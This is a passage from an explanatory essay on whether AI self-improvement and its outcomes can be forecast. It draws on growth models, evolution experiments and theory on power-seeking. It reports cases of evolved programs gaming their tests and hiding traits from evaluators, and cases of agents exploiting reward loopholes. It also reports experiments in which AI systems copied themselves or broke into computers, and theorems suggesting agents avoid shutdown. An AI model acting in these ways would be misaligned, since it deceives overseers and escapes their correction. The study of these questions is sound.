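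The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about the loop's speed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous problems in about three years. He thinks both fields contain many easy discoveries for anyone persistent enough to look. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require an expensive training run.

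### The case that easy gains run out

Thorstad's main objection is that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not justified the growth they assume. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Robin Hanson has similarly objected to runaway self-improvement on the grounds that a system will tend to find the easy improvements first.

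Few people on the other side deny that ideas become harder to find, which is what any β above zero means. The loop still accelerates if λ is larger than β. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, capacity doubled about every two years, or some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity fell eighteenfold. To keep up that pace, research effort must therefore have grown about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That gives about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, or an r of about 5.

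This figure is too high to apply to AI software, because the effort behind it included growing spending on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, and a software loop on fixed chips would not have that spending. But it shows that research can become much harder while extra effort still brings much more than proportional gains. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas's economic model, according to Noahpinion, suggests that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but harder research alone doesn't establish whether r is below 1.

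Thorstad has a stronger argument when he asks how long the acceleration would last. The hypothesis requires rapid growth to continue until machines are as far above humans as humans are above mice, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. He discusses a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Historical estimates of r can't support a forecast like that, because researchers have observed r only in the early part of the range.

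By Chan and colleagues' figures, an intelligence explosion would take around nine doublings and could end long before machines reached the level Thorstad has in mind. Someone can therefore accept his argument against unlimited growth and still think it quite likely that a company will make ten years of progress in two.

### What the current pace shows

Most analysts agree that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and others ask when AI systems could keep accelerating progress without any growth in human labour or chips. Drawing on this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not reached that threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the threshold is further away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he calculated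 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

Naam saw no sign at the time that progress was speeding up. In its assessment that month, Anthropic also did not claim a sustained doubling of the pace. According to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

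In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a higher estimate after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It guessed that AI systems accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although people still directed the research and used the systems mainly as assistants.

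The estimate was higher partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looked only at public models, as Naam had to, could reasonably have missed the change. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes several doubts METR had about its result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look fast. Allowing for such problems, METR put the true figure between 1.3 and 3.

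Even an exact doubling wouldn't show whether r is above 1. The growth model describes a loop in which AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, and neither is true of Anthropic's research. When a company hands more of its work to AI systems, research effort rises and progress speeds up, whatever the value of r. At r = 0.8, the pace of progress might double while the company was automating its research, then fall once nothing was left to automate.

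Surveys of researchers are even less informative. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If research effort had risen twelvefold and the pace had only doubled, λ would be about 0.28, far below the values that Ho and Whitfill found. More probably, the employees overestimated the gain. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered without much thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

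METR found no significant obstacle in algorithms, chips or data that would halt the acceleration over the following 12 months. It also said that it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public has an estimate of the pace and very little of the information needed to extend it.

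### Measurements that would narrow the range

Experiments could help to estimate some of the missing numbers. A company could give the same research problem to groups of AI researchers of different sizes, each with the same number of chips, and compare how much each group improved the software. This would help to estimate λ. The company could then keep the groups the same and vary the number of chips, which would show how badly a shortage of chips holds research back. To find out whether small experiments are enough, it could rank proposed improvements on small models and check whether the ranking held on a large one.

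Existing records would also help. Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, since estimates of r depend on it. Records of how long an improvement takes to reach the systems that do the research would give the generation time. Companies could also report which tasks people still do and how many hours these take, which would be more useful than the percentage of code that AI systems write.

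In the earlier example, ten doublings take 30 months if r = 1 and 17 months if r = 1.2. An estimate of r would have to be accurate to within about 0.1 to tell these cases apart reliably, but the intervals from Ho and Whitfill are between 1.4 and 2.3 wide.

Better data might still not produce agreement. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe in what they are building. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people who disagree about the pace often start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the dispute. For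 example, a sceptic who expects experiments to become the bottleneck can accept that progress has doubled and still predict a plateau.

Measuring r today also can't show how long it will stay at that value. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can only get so much out of a given set of chips. They don't know how much progress is possible before that happens.

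## What biological and digital evolution show about predictability

Growth models forecast how quickly AI systems will improve, but not what the improved systems will be like. Biologists have studied both how fast organisms that nobody designed change and what they become, and some writers use these findings to forecast how AI will develop. Whether the findings apply to AI depends on what "evolution" means once machines help to guide it.

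### Three kinds of machine evolution

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, point out that a process can meet all three whether its variation is random or planned, and whether nature or a person does the selecting. Machines can therefore evolve in at least three ways:

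- Blind evolution: changes arise at random, and whatever gets copied most becomes common. Bacteria evolve this way. So did the programs in Tierra, a system built by Tom Ray in 1990, which copied themselves with errors and competed for a computer's memory and processing time.
- Breeding: people decide which variants to keep, as dog breeders do and as AI companies do when they choose which model to develop further.
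- Self-design: AI systems propose the changes to their successors. People may still do the selecting, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where agents rewrote their own code but people had chosen the tests.

An equation published by George Price in 1972 helps to show how each kind affects prediction. It divides the change in a population's average from one generation to the next into two parts:

change in average = effect of selection + average difference between offspring and their selected parents

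Suppose half of all models write 100-word answers and half write 200-word answers, and developers make three times as many successors from the second group. If successors write answers of the same length as their parents', the average rises from 150 words to 175. But if every parent designs successors whose answers are 40 words shorter than its own, the average falls to 135, even though the developers favoured long answers.

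Random mutations are usually small, so someone who knows which traits help an organism reproduce can often forecast the direction of blind evolution. When people breed organisms, their selection criteria are a good guide to the result, although they may also get traits they didn't select for. Systems that design their own successors are harder to forecast because a single redesign can outweigh the effect of selection, and people may be unable to predict what a more capable system will change.

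*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their descendants, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. This allocation is the design's fitness, the measure of how much it reproduces. Harris proved that average fitness need not rise and can fall towards zero, because a successful system may design unsuccessful descendants.

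A design's fitness can also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper reports this problem with test scores. Suppose model P and each of its descendants get enough computing power to produce two successors, while model Q gets enough for only one but each of its descendants gets enough for three. P has more descendants than Q in the second generation (4 to 3) but fewer in the third (8 to 9).

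Harris showed that fitness converges on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The model leaves out systems that communicate with each other or adapt their designs to what people reward, which capable systems might well do.

### Replaying the history of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to a distant point and letting it run again. He thought that any replay would take a radically different path, and he doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays. He attributed this partly to chance and partly to contingency, the dependence of each step on the steps before it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way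 contingency can arise, which is that a mutation may help an organism only if it already has certain other mutations.

Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, reached the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that runs downhill and inevitably ends up in the ocean. He argued that life on Earth offers a finite number of niches, each with a finite number of engineering solutions, so separate lineages keep arriving at the same ones. This is called convergent evolution, and a famous example is the *Anolis* lizards of the Caribbean, which evolved similar ranges of body types on different islands.

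Both can be right if they are talking about different levels of detail. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, accepts that nobody can predict when a particular mutation will appear, but finds some predictability at higher levels over long periods. A survey of known genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts found that similar traits had often evolved separately through mutations in the same genes. *Homo sapiens* is a very specific result, so Gould could be right that it would not recur even if eyes and wings would.

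### Lenski's long-term experiment

Biologists can rerun evolution in bacteria, though not the whole history of life. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day, his team moves a small share of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, which the bacteria soon use up. The team also freezes samples every 500 generations so it can later revive them and compare them with their descendants.

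Fitness, measured by direct competition with the ancestor, has risen in a similar way in all twelve populations. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70% faster than the ancestor on average. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that a simple curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations accurately predicted average fitness over the next 30,000. The forecast did not require knowledge of any of the mutations involved.

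The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that cells in one population evolved the ability to do so after 15 years, and that no other population had evolved it after 30.

The change might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the change required only one rare mutation, early samples should have been as likely as late ones to produce citrate users.

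Researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. The researchers concluded in 2008 that at least one mutation that made the ability easier to evolve had appeared by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before anyone observed the ability.

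The ability evolves much more readily under other conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in an environment where citrate was almost the only food left, and citrate users evolved within 12 to 100 generations. So the innovation was contingent in Lenski's flasks partly because a slight ability to use citrate gave a cell little benefit while it was competing for glucose. An innovation can therefore be hard to predict under one set of selection pressures and close to inevitable under another.

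Digital organisms show a similar mixture of regularity and contingency. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Lenski and others in Avida, a system of self-copying programs. The most complex task was to determine whether two numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved the ability to do this, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions. In two cases, a mutation on the way to this ability halved the organism's fitness, so an observer who tracked only fitness would have taken it for a failure.

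AI progress may show the same mixture, but Lenski's fitness curve comes from populations that lived in almost identical conditions for decades, whereas AI developers keep changing their data, chips and tests. A single innovation can also disrupt an overall trend. After bacteria that could feed on citrate took over one of Lenski's flasks, the flask held several times as many bacteria as before, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend.

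### Surprises in digital evolution

Engineers also use evolution to design things. They write a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate, then repeatedly copy the best candidates with random changes. The results often surprise the engineers.

For example, one evolved oscillator turned out to be a radio receiver. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell attribute this partly to testing real circuits in a real room, and partly to using components that had no fixed roles and responded to many physical influences. They argue that only physical systems in real environments can produce new sensors in this way.

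Simulations have surprises of their own, however. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 cases, including these three:

- In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, scoring each by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that simply fell over, because falling was fast. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.
- A program that repaired faulty software scored its candidates by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring program gave perfect marks to that candidate and to others that were still broken.
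- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant for a while, then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying when they received them.

Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying. When Ofria made the test inputs match those in the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. Some therefore passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

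These surprises all happen because selection keeps whatever scores well in the environment used for scoring. The experimenter's intentions have no effect unless they are part of the score. There are usually many ways to score well, and an unintended one is often simpler. For example, a tall body that falls over is much easier to evolve than working legs.

An engineer who understands this can predict that a long search will probably find a gap between the score and the goal if one exists, but she usually can't predict which gap. The anecdotes don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues specifically asked researchers for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions. Modern AI systems can have the same problem. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that agents that define their own rewards may exploit loopholes in those rewards.

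### Whether competition would make AI systems selfish

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used evolution to forecast the character of future AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Boudry and Friederich set out his argument roughly as follows:

1. There will be many AI systems, and they will differ from one another.
2. Companies compete, so they will keep and copy some systems more than others.
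3. New systems will inherit features from the successful ones.
4. AI systems will therefore undergo natural selection.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits, because altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives.
6. AI systems will therefore tend to become selfish and seek dominance.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the fifth step is true only of blind evolution. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they mostly want obedient ones. Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems that planned their own successors would not be evolving blindly either. They don't claim that human selection makes AI safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might select for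 lethal systems. They also set aside the separate argument that selfish behaviour would serve almost any goal.

Their objection defeats the argument as Hendrycks stated it, because his conclusion doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions alone. But breeders don't always get what they want, even when they control reproduction. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 copies of a language model in a simulated market and gave them arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives. When a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one and had the same language model write its prompt by rewriting a successful copy's prompt.

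Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, each token of output cost 1, so an agent that used 309 tokens per answer went bankrupt in its fifth round. For comparison, the researchers also ran populations without money, in which they chose the agents to replace and the prompts to copy at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each:

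| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per agent, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| No money | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. The agents weren't scheming, since Pilgrim and colleagues never told them about the payments or whether their answers were correct. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and length go together, so they could have predicted the collapse. In a real market, people may not know which traits are linked. The experiment shows that competition can produce a bad trait that nobody selected for, though inaccurate arithmetic is very different from a desire for dominance.

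Breeding also works only on traits the breeder can detect. Boudry and Friederich consider whether AI systems might hide selfish motives from the people selecting them. They argue that a system would already have to be selfish to want to do this, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect such traits to build up gradually without developers noticing and selecting against them.

Ofria's organisms contradict the first part of that reply. They had no motives, yet they evolved to hide their copying speed because his test removed those that didn't. Harris also showed that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception as well as capability. He suggests basing fitness on objective criteria instead of human judgement. This may help, but Ofria's test was already objective, and the organisms still evolved to pass it by hiding their copying speed.

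### How close AI is to blind evolution

Most of the disagreement in 2026 has been about whether AI systems might escape human-controlled breeding altogether. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. They argued that some current methods are moving towards ecosystem scenarios. They also argued that the comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring, because farmers select for traits such as milk yield that don't affect their control over the animal, while developers select for cognitive ability, which may reduce their control over AI systems.

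In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet*, Boudry replied that chess programs have become far stronger than people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about systems that write code and use the internet, since a chess program only chooses moves. He had a better answer to their objection that no single breeder is in charge, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published it. Boudry answered that no single breeder was in charge of dogs or crops either, and that thousands of breeders with different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same dangerous trait.

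Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that this is not yet evolution. Evolution by selection would also require the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit.

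Both sides agree that self-copying systems competing without human control would be dangerous, and that imperfect attempts to destroy them would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks such systems will probably escape human control at some point, but expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. That comparison holds only if defenders can respond about as fast as the systems change, which is far from certain if AI systems redesign themselves.

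Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurements. They propose assessing both the model and the whole system in which it operates. At a minimum, an inspector would need to know whether the system can copy itself, whether changes pass from one copy to the next, and who decides which copies keep running.

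## General features of the outcome that can be predicted

Nobody knows whether people will keep control over which AI systems get copied. Some writers argue that people can still predict a few features of the outcome, because almost any course of development would lead to them.

### Bostrom's reply to Vinge

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, Nick Bostrom complained that people used the word "singularity" for three ideas: extremely rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He doubted that unpredictability would follow from the other two. He argued that it is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know much about the world after superintelligence, however hard they try. If they believed this, they would have no reason to steer towards a good outcome, since they couldn't tell which actions would help.

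This consequence is unwelcome, but it doesn't make the claim false. To show that, Bostrom had to name something people could know. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested a more ambitious idea, the track hypothesis:

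1. People will create the first superintelligences or turn into them, so they can influence what those minds value.
2. Superintelligences will have the technology to make the world fit their values.
3. The most influential people of the time will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values.
4. Each of these values is best satisfied by some particular state of the world, and the world will probably settle into one of those states.

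He called these courses of events tracks because, once the world was on one, it would stay on it to the end. A forecaster would therefore need to know what a superintelligence values but not what it will invent.

Bostrom cautioned that the builders might make a serious mistake and create a superintelligence with values nobody intended. Even if people knew its values, he added, they might be unable to work out what the resulting world would look like, for example which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. They might also be unable to imagine living in such a world, and in that sense he accepted Vinge's comparison with goldfish.

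The first caveat is more damaging than he thought at the time. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only goal was to fill the universe with park benches, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. By 2012 he thought it would probably be easier to build a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. If so, the list of possible tracks is no longer short, because it includes many that nobody would choose.

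### Three grounds for prediction

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, also defended the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A system's intelligence therefore tells us very little about what it wants. He suggested three other grounds for predicting its behaviour:

- Design: if the designers can give a system a goal that it will stably pursue, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
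- Inheritance: if someone creates a system by copying a human brain, it may keep that person's motives, provided that neither the copying nor later enhancements corrupt them.
- Convergent instrumental reasons: if some subgoals would help with almost any final goal, a system intelligent enough to recognise this will probably pursue them.

The first ground is weak for systems like model A, because their developers may not know what goals they have learned to pursue. In a self-improvement loop, the goal would also have to persist from each generation to the next. The second ground may not apply to language models, even though they learn from human writing. Bostrom was thinking of detailed copies of brains, and a language model could learn to imitate human motives without having them.

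The third ground requires no detailed knowledge of the system's final goal. It becomes more useful as the system becomes more intelligent, just as a chess match becomes easier to predict as the stronger player's lead grows.

### Convergent instrumental goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. His argument runs roughly as follows:

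1. A system that pursues a goal can usually do so better if it understands and improves itself.
2. To decide what counts as an improvement, it has to be clear about what it wants. It will therefore tend to express its goals as a utility function.
3. It will then try to act like a rational agent in economics, choosing whatever best serves that function.
4. It will usually protect the function from changes, because a system with a different function would work towards something else.
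5. It will also protect itself and acquire resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with both.

*AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the same subject, illustrates the second step with a chess program that also has to play checkers. When the two goals conflict, the program needs a way to weigh them against each other. A chess robot also illustrates the last step, since it could use money to buy chess books, tuition and computing time, even if its designers never mentioned money.

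Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom made a similar list and discussed exceptions to each item:

| Convergent goal | Why it usually helps | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | A system that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A program with many copies may not need any particular one to survive |
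| Keeping its final goals | A system with new goals may abandon the old ones | It may adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it |
| Better thinking | Better decisions achieve more | It may already have reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | The same resources produce more of what it wants | The technology may cost more than it is worth |
| More resources | Most projects need matter and energy | Rivals may already hold everything within reach |

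Bostrom didn't claim that such goals make a system's specific actions predictable, since the system may pursue them in ways nobody has thought of. This is Vingean uncertainty again, although here people predict the subgoals without knowing the final goal.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make the argument mathematical. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined its power in a state s as

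power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is higher for agents that give more weight to later rewards. The average covers all the goals the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at whatever goal the agent turns out to have.

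Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, states with more options give the agent at least as much power. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving to such states tends to be the best choice. To see why, suppose an agent can either shut down or go through a door and choose one of three rooms, and then stays where it is forever. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four final states. Shutting down earns the highest reward in only six, so a patient agent would avoid it in the other 18.

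Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even if AI systems sometimes seek power, they might not seek enough to take permanent control from people.

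He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had five states in the example above, the highest reward would be there in five-eighths of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that reasoning were sound, engineers could make AI systems safe simply by adding sheep-counting states. It is much more plausible that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

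The theorems count the possible ways of assigning rewards, but training doesn't pick one of these at random. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse values are possible, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible criminal value systems without making him more likely to have one.

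He thinks language models have a similar advantage because they understand moral reasons. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do over weeks of unsupervised work. The agent that defeated the check for fabrication in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments also ran on a language model.

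In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assumed that an agent learns one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. How far this applies to a real model depends on which of those goals its training tends to produce, and nobody can yet calculate that.

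Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes that a superintelligence's desires are random, and finds less convergence than Bostrom did. The superintelligence would still be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that in many situations preserve its desires, or that leave it more options later. As an example of the last bias, suppose someone offers an agent five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. There is only a one in five chance that it likes the first prize best, so it will probably wait.

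Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources. A system that only wants to deliver some milk as soon as possible would waste time by improving itself first. The bias towards options that lead to more choices can endanger the system. If a safe option ends the game but surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, a system with random desires will tend to play. But Gallow accepts that gaining resources and gaining choices can overlap, and in practice they probably often do.

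*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a position between Omohundro's and the critics'. Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that this may not help us predict much, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power until we know its goals. For example, a laboratory may be more useful than a fleet of lorries to a system whose goal is to cure diseases, but less useful to one whose goal is to deliver food. He expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible, because control over nearly everything would help with nearly any goal, but it is also the most dangerous case to test.

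The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting which behaviours to test for in trained models than for estimating how likely those behaviours are. An engineer can check whether a model resists shutdown when it has unfinished work, but she can't calculate the probability that it will resist by counting the states it could reach.

### Physical limits

Some constraints don't depend on a system's goals. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must produce heat. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in only one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy. At temperature T, this requires at least

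E = kT ln 2

of heat. At 300 K, or about room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 10^9 joules a second, which permits at most about 3.5 × 10^29 erasures a second at that temperature, whoever designs the computer.

Landauer's limit applies only to irreversible computing, which destroys information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, without having to erase a bit at each one. Current chips are also far from the limit. A leading AI chip from 2023 uses roughly 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation, several hundred million times the minimum for erasing a bit, although each operation erases many bits. The limit is reliable, but it helps very little in predicting the next few successors.

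The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can expand. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started, so each doubling of the volume takes longer than the last. As Bostrom notes, an agent's resources can therefore grow only at a polynomial rate in the long run, whatever happens to its intelligence early on.

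AI systems also face limits on their own foresight. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses Neil Lawrence's argument that errors accumulate as a forecaster looks further ahead, so additional intelligence eventually brings little benefit. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, for example, a system with measurements a thousand times as accurate could see only about 20 days further. But the paper points out that people may be far from this limit. In one forecasting tournament, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. An AI system could therefore foresee much more than people can and still be unable to predict what its own successors will lead to.

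### An economy of artificial minds

Robin Hanson, the economist who disputed Vinge's goldfish comparison, has made the fullest attempt to apply standard economics to artificial minds. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world in which companies can scan human brains and run them as software. These emulations would be human minds in new circumstances, so he expected existing economics and social science to apply to them reasonably well. His argument about wages is the simplest example:

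1. Copying a trained worker costs very little compared with raising and educating a person.
2. As long as an extra copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making one.
3. The new copies compete for work, which lowers wages.
4. In a competitive market, wages therefore fall until they are close to the cost of running a copy.

If an emulation cost $1 an hour to run and earned $30, its owner, or the emulation itself, would have a strong incentive to make more copies, which would push wages down towards $1. A person who could do only the same work could not live on that. But total output would grow very fast, so people who owned land, shares or computers could become rich. Hanson thought the economy might double every month or so.

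This argument depends only on cheap copying, competition and owners who want to make money, so it also applies to AI systems that are not modelled on humans. Hanson's more detailed predictions about working habits and social lives depend much more on the emulations' resemblance to people.

A government could prevent the fall in wages by limiting the number of copies, and a company with a monopoly might choose to do so. Hanson assumed relatively little regulation. He also thought that the age of emulations, the period his forecast covers, might last only a calendar year or two before something else replaced it.

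### Lock-in

Competition would keep changing the world, but it might also end. Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, persists for a very long time. Many rulers have wanted their laws or religion to last forever, but they died, their heirs wanted something else or rivals defeated them. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems with all the mental abilities of people could remove these obstacles:

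1. Computers can store a detailed description of someone's values, or an AI system that holds them, and correct any errors in the stored copies.
2. AI systems don't have to age or die, and an institution run by them could restore a faulty system from a stored copy.
3. When new questions arise, the institution could consult the stored system about how the original values apply.
4. If the institution had no serious rivals, it could pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

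The first step requires only familiar engineering. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every bit, checks them regularly and resets them all to the majority value. If each copy has an independent 0.001 chance of changing between checks, the chance of losing the correct value is about 3 × 10^−6 per check. With five copies, it is about 10^−8. A stored copy of the original could also protect against drift across generations, because each successor could be compared with it instead of only with its parent.

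The third step is more doubtful. A stored system may have learned to apply its values only in situations like those in its training. A million years later, it might still give consistent answers that its creators would have hated. The outcome would be just as stable, but it would preserve values that nobody chose.

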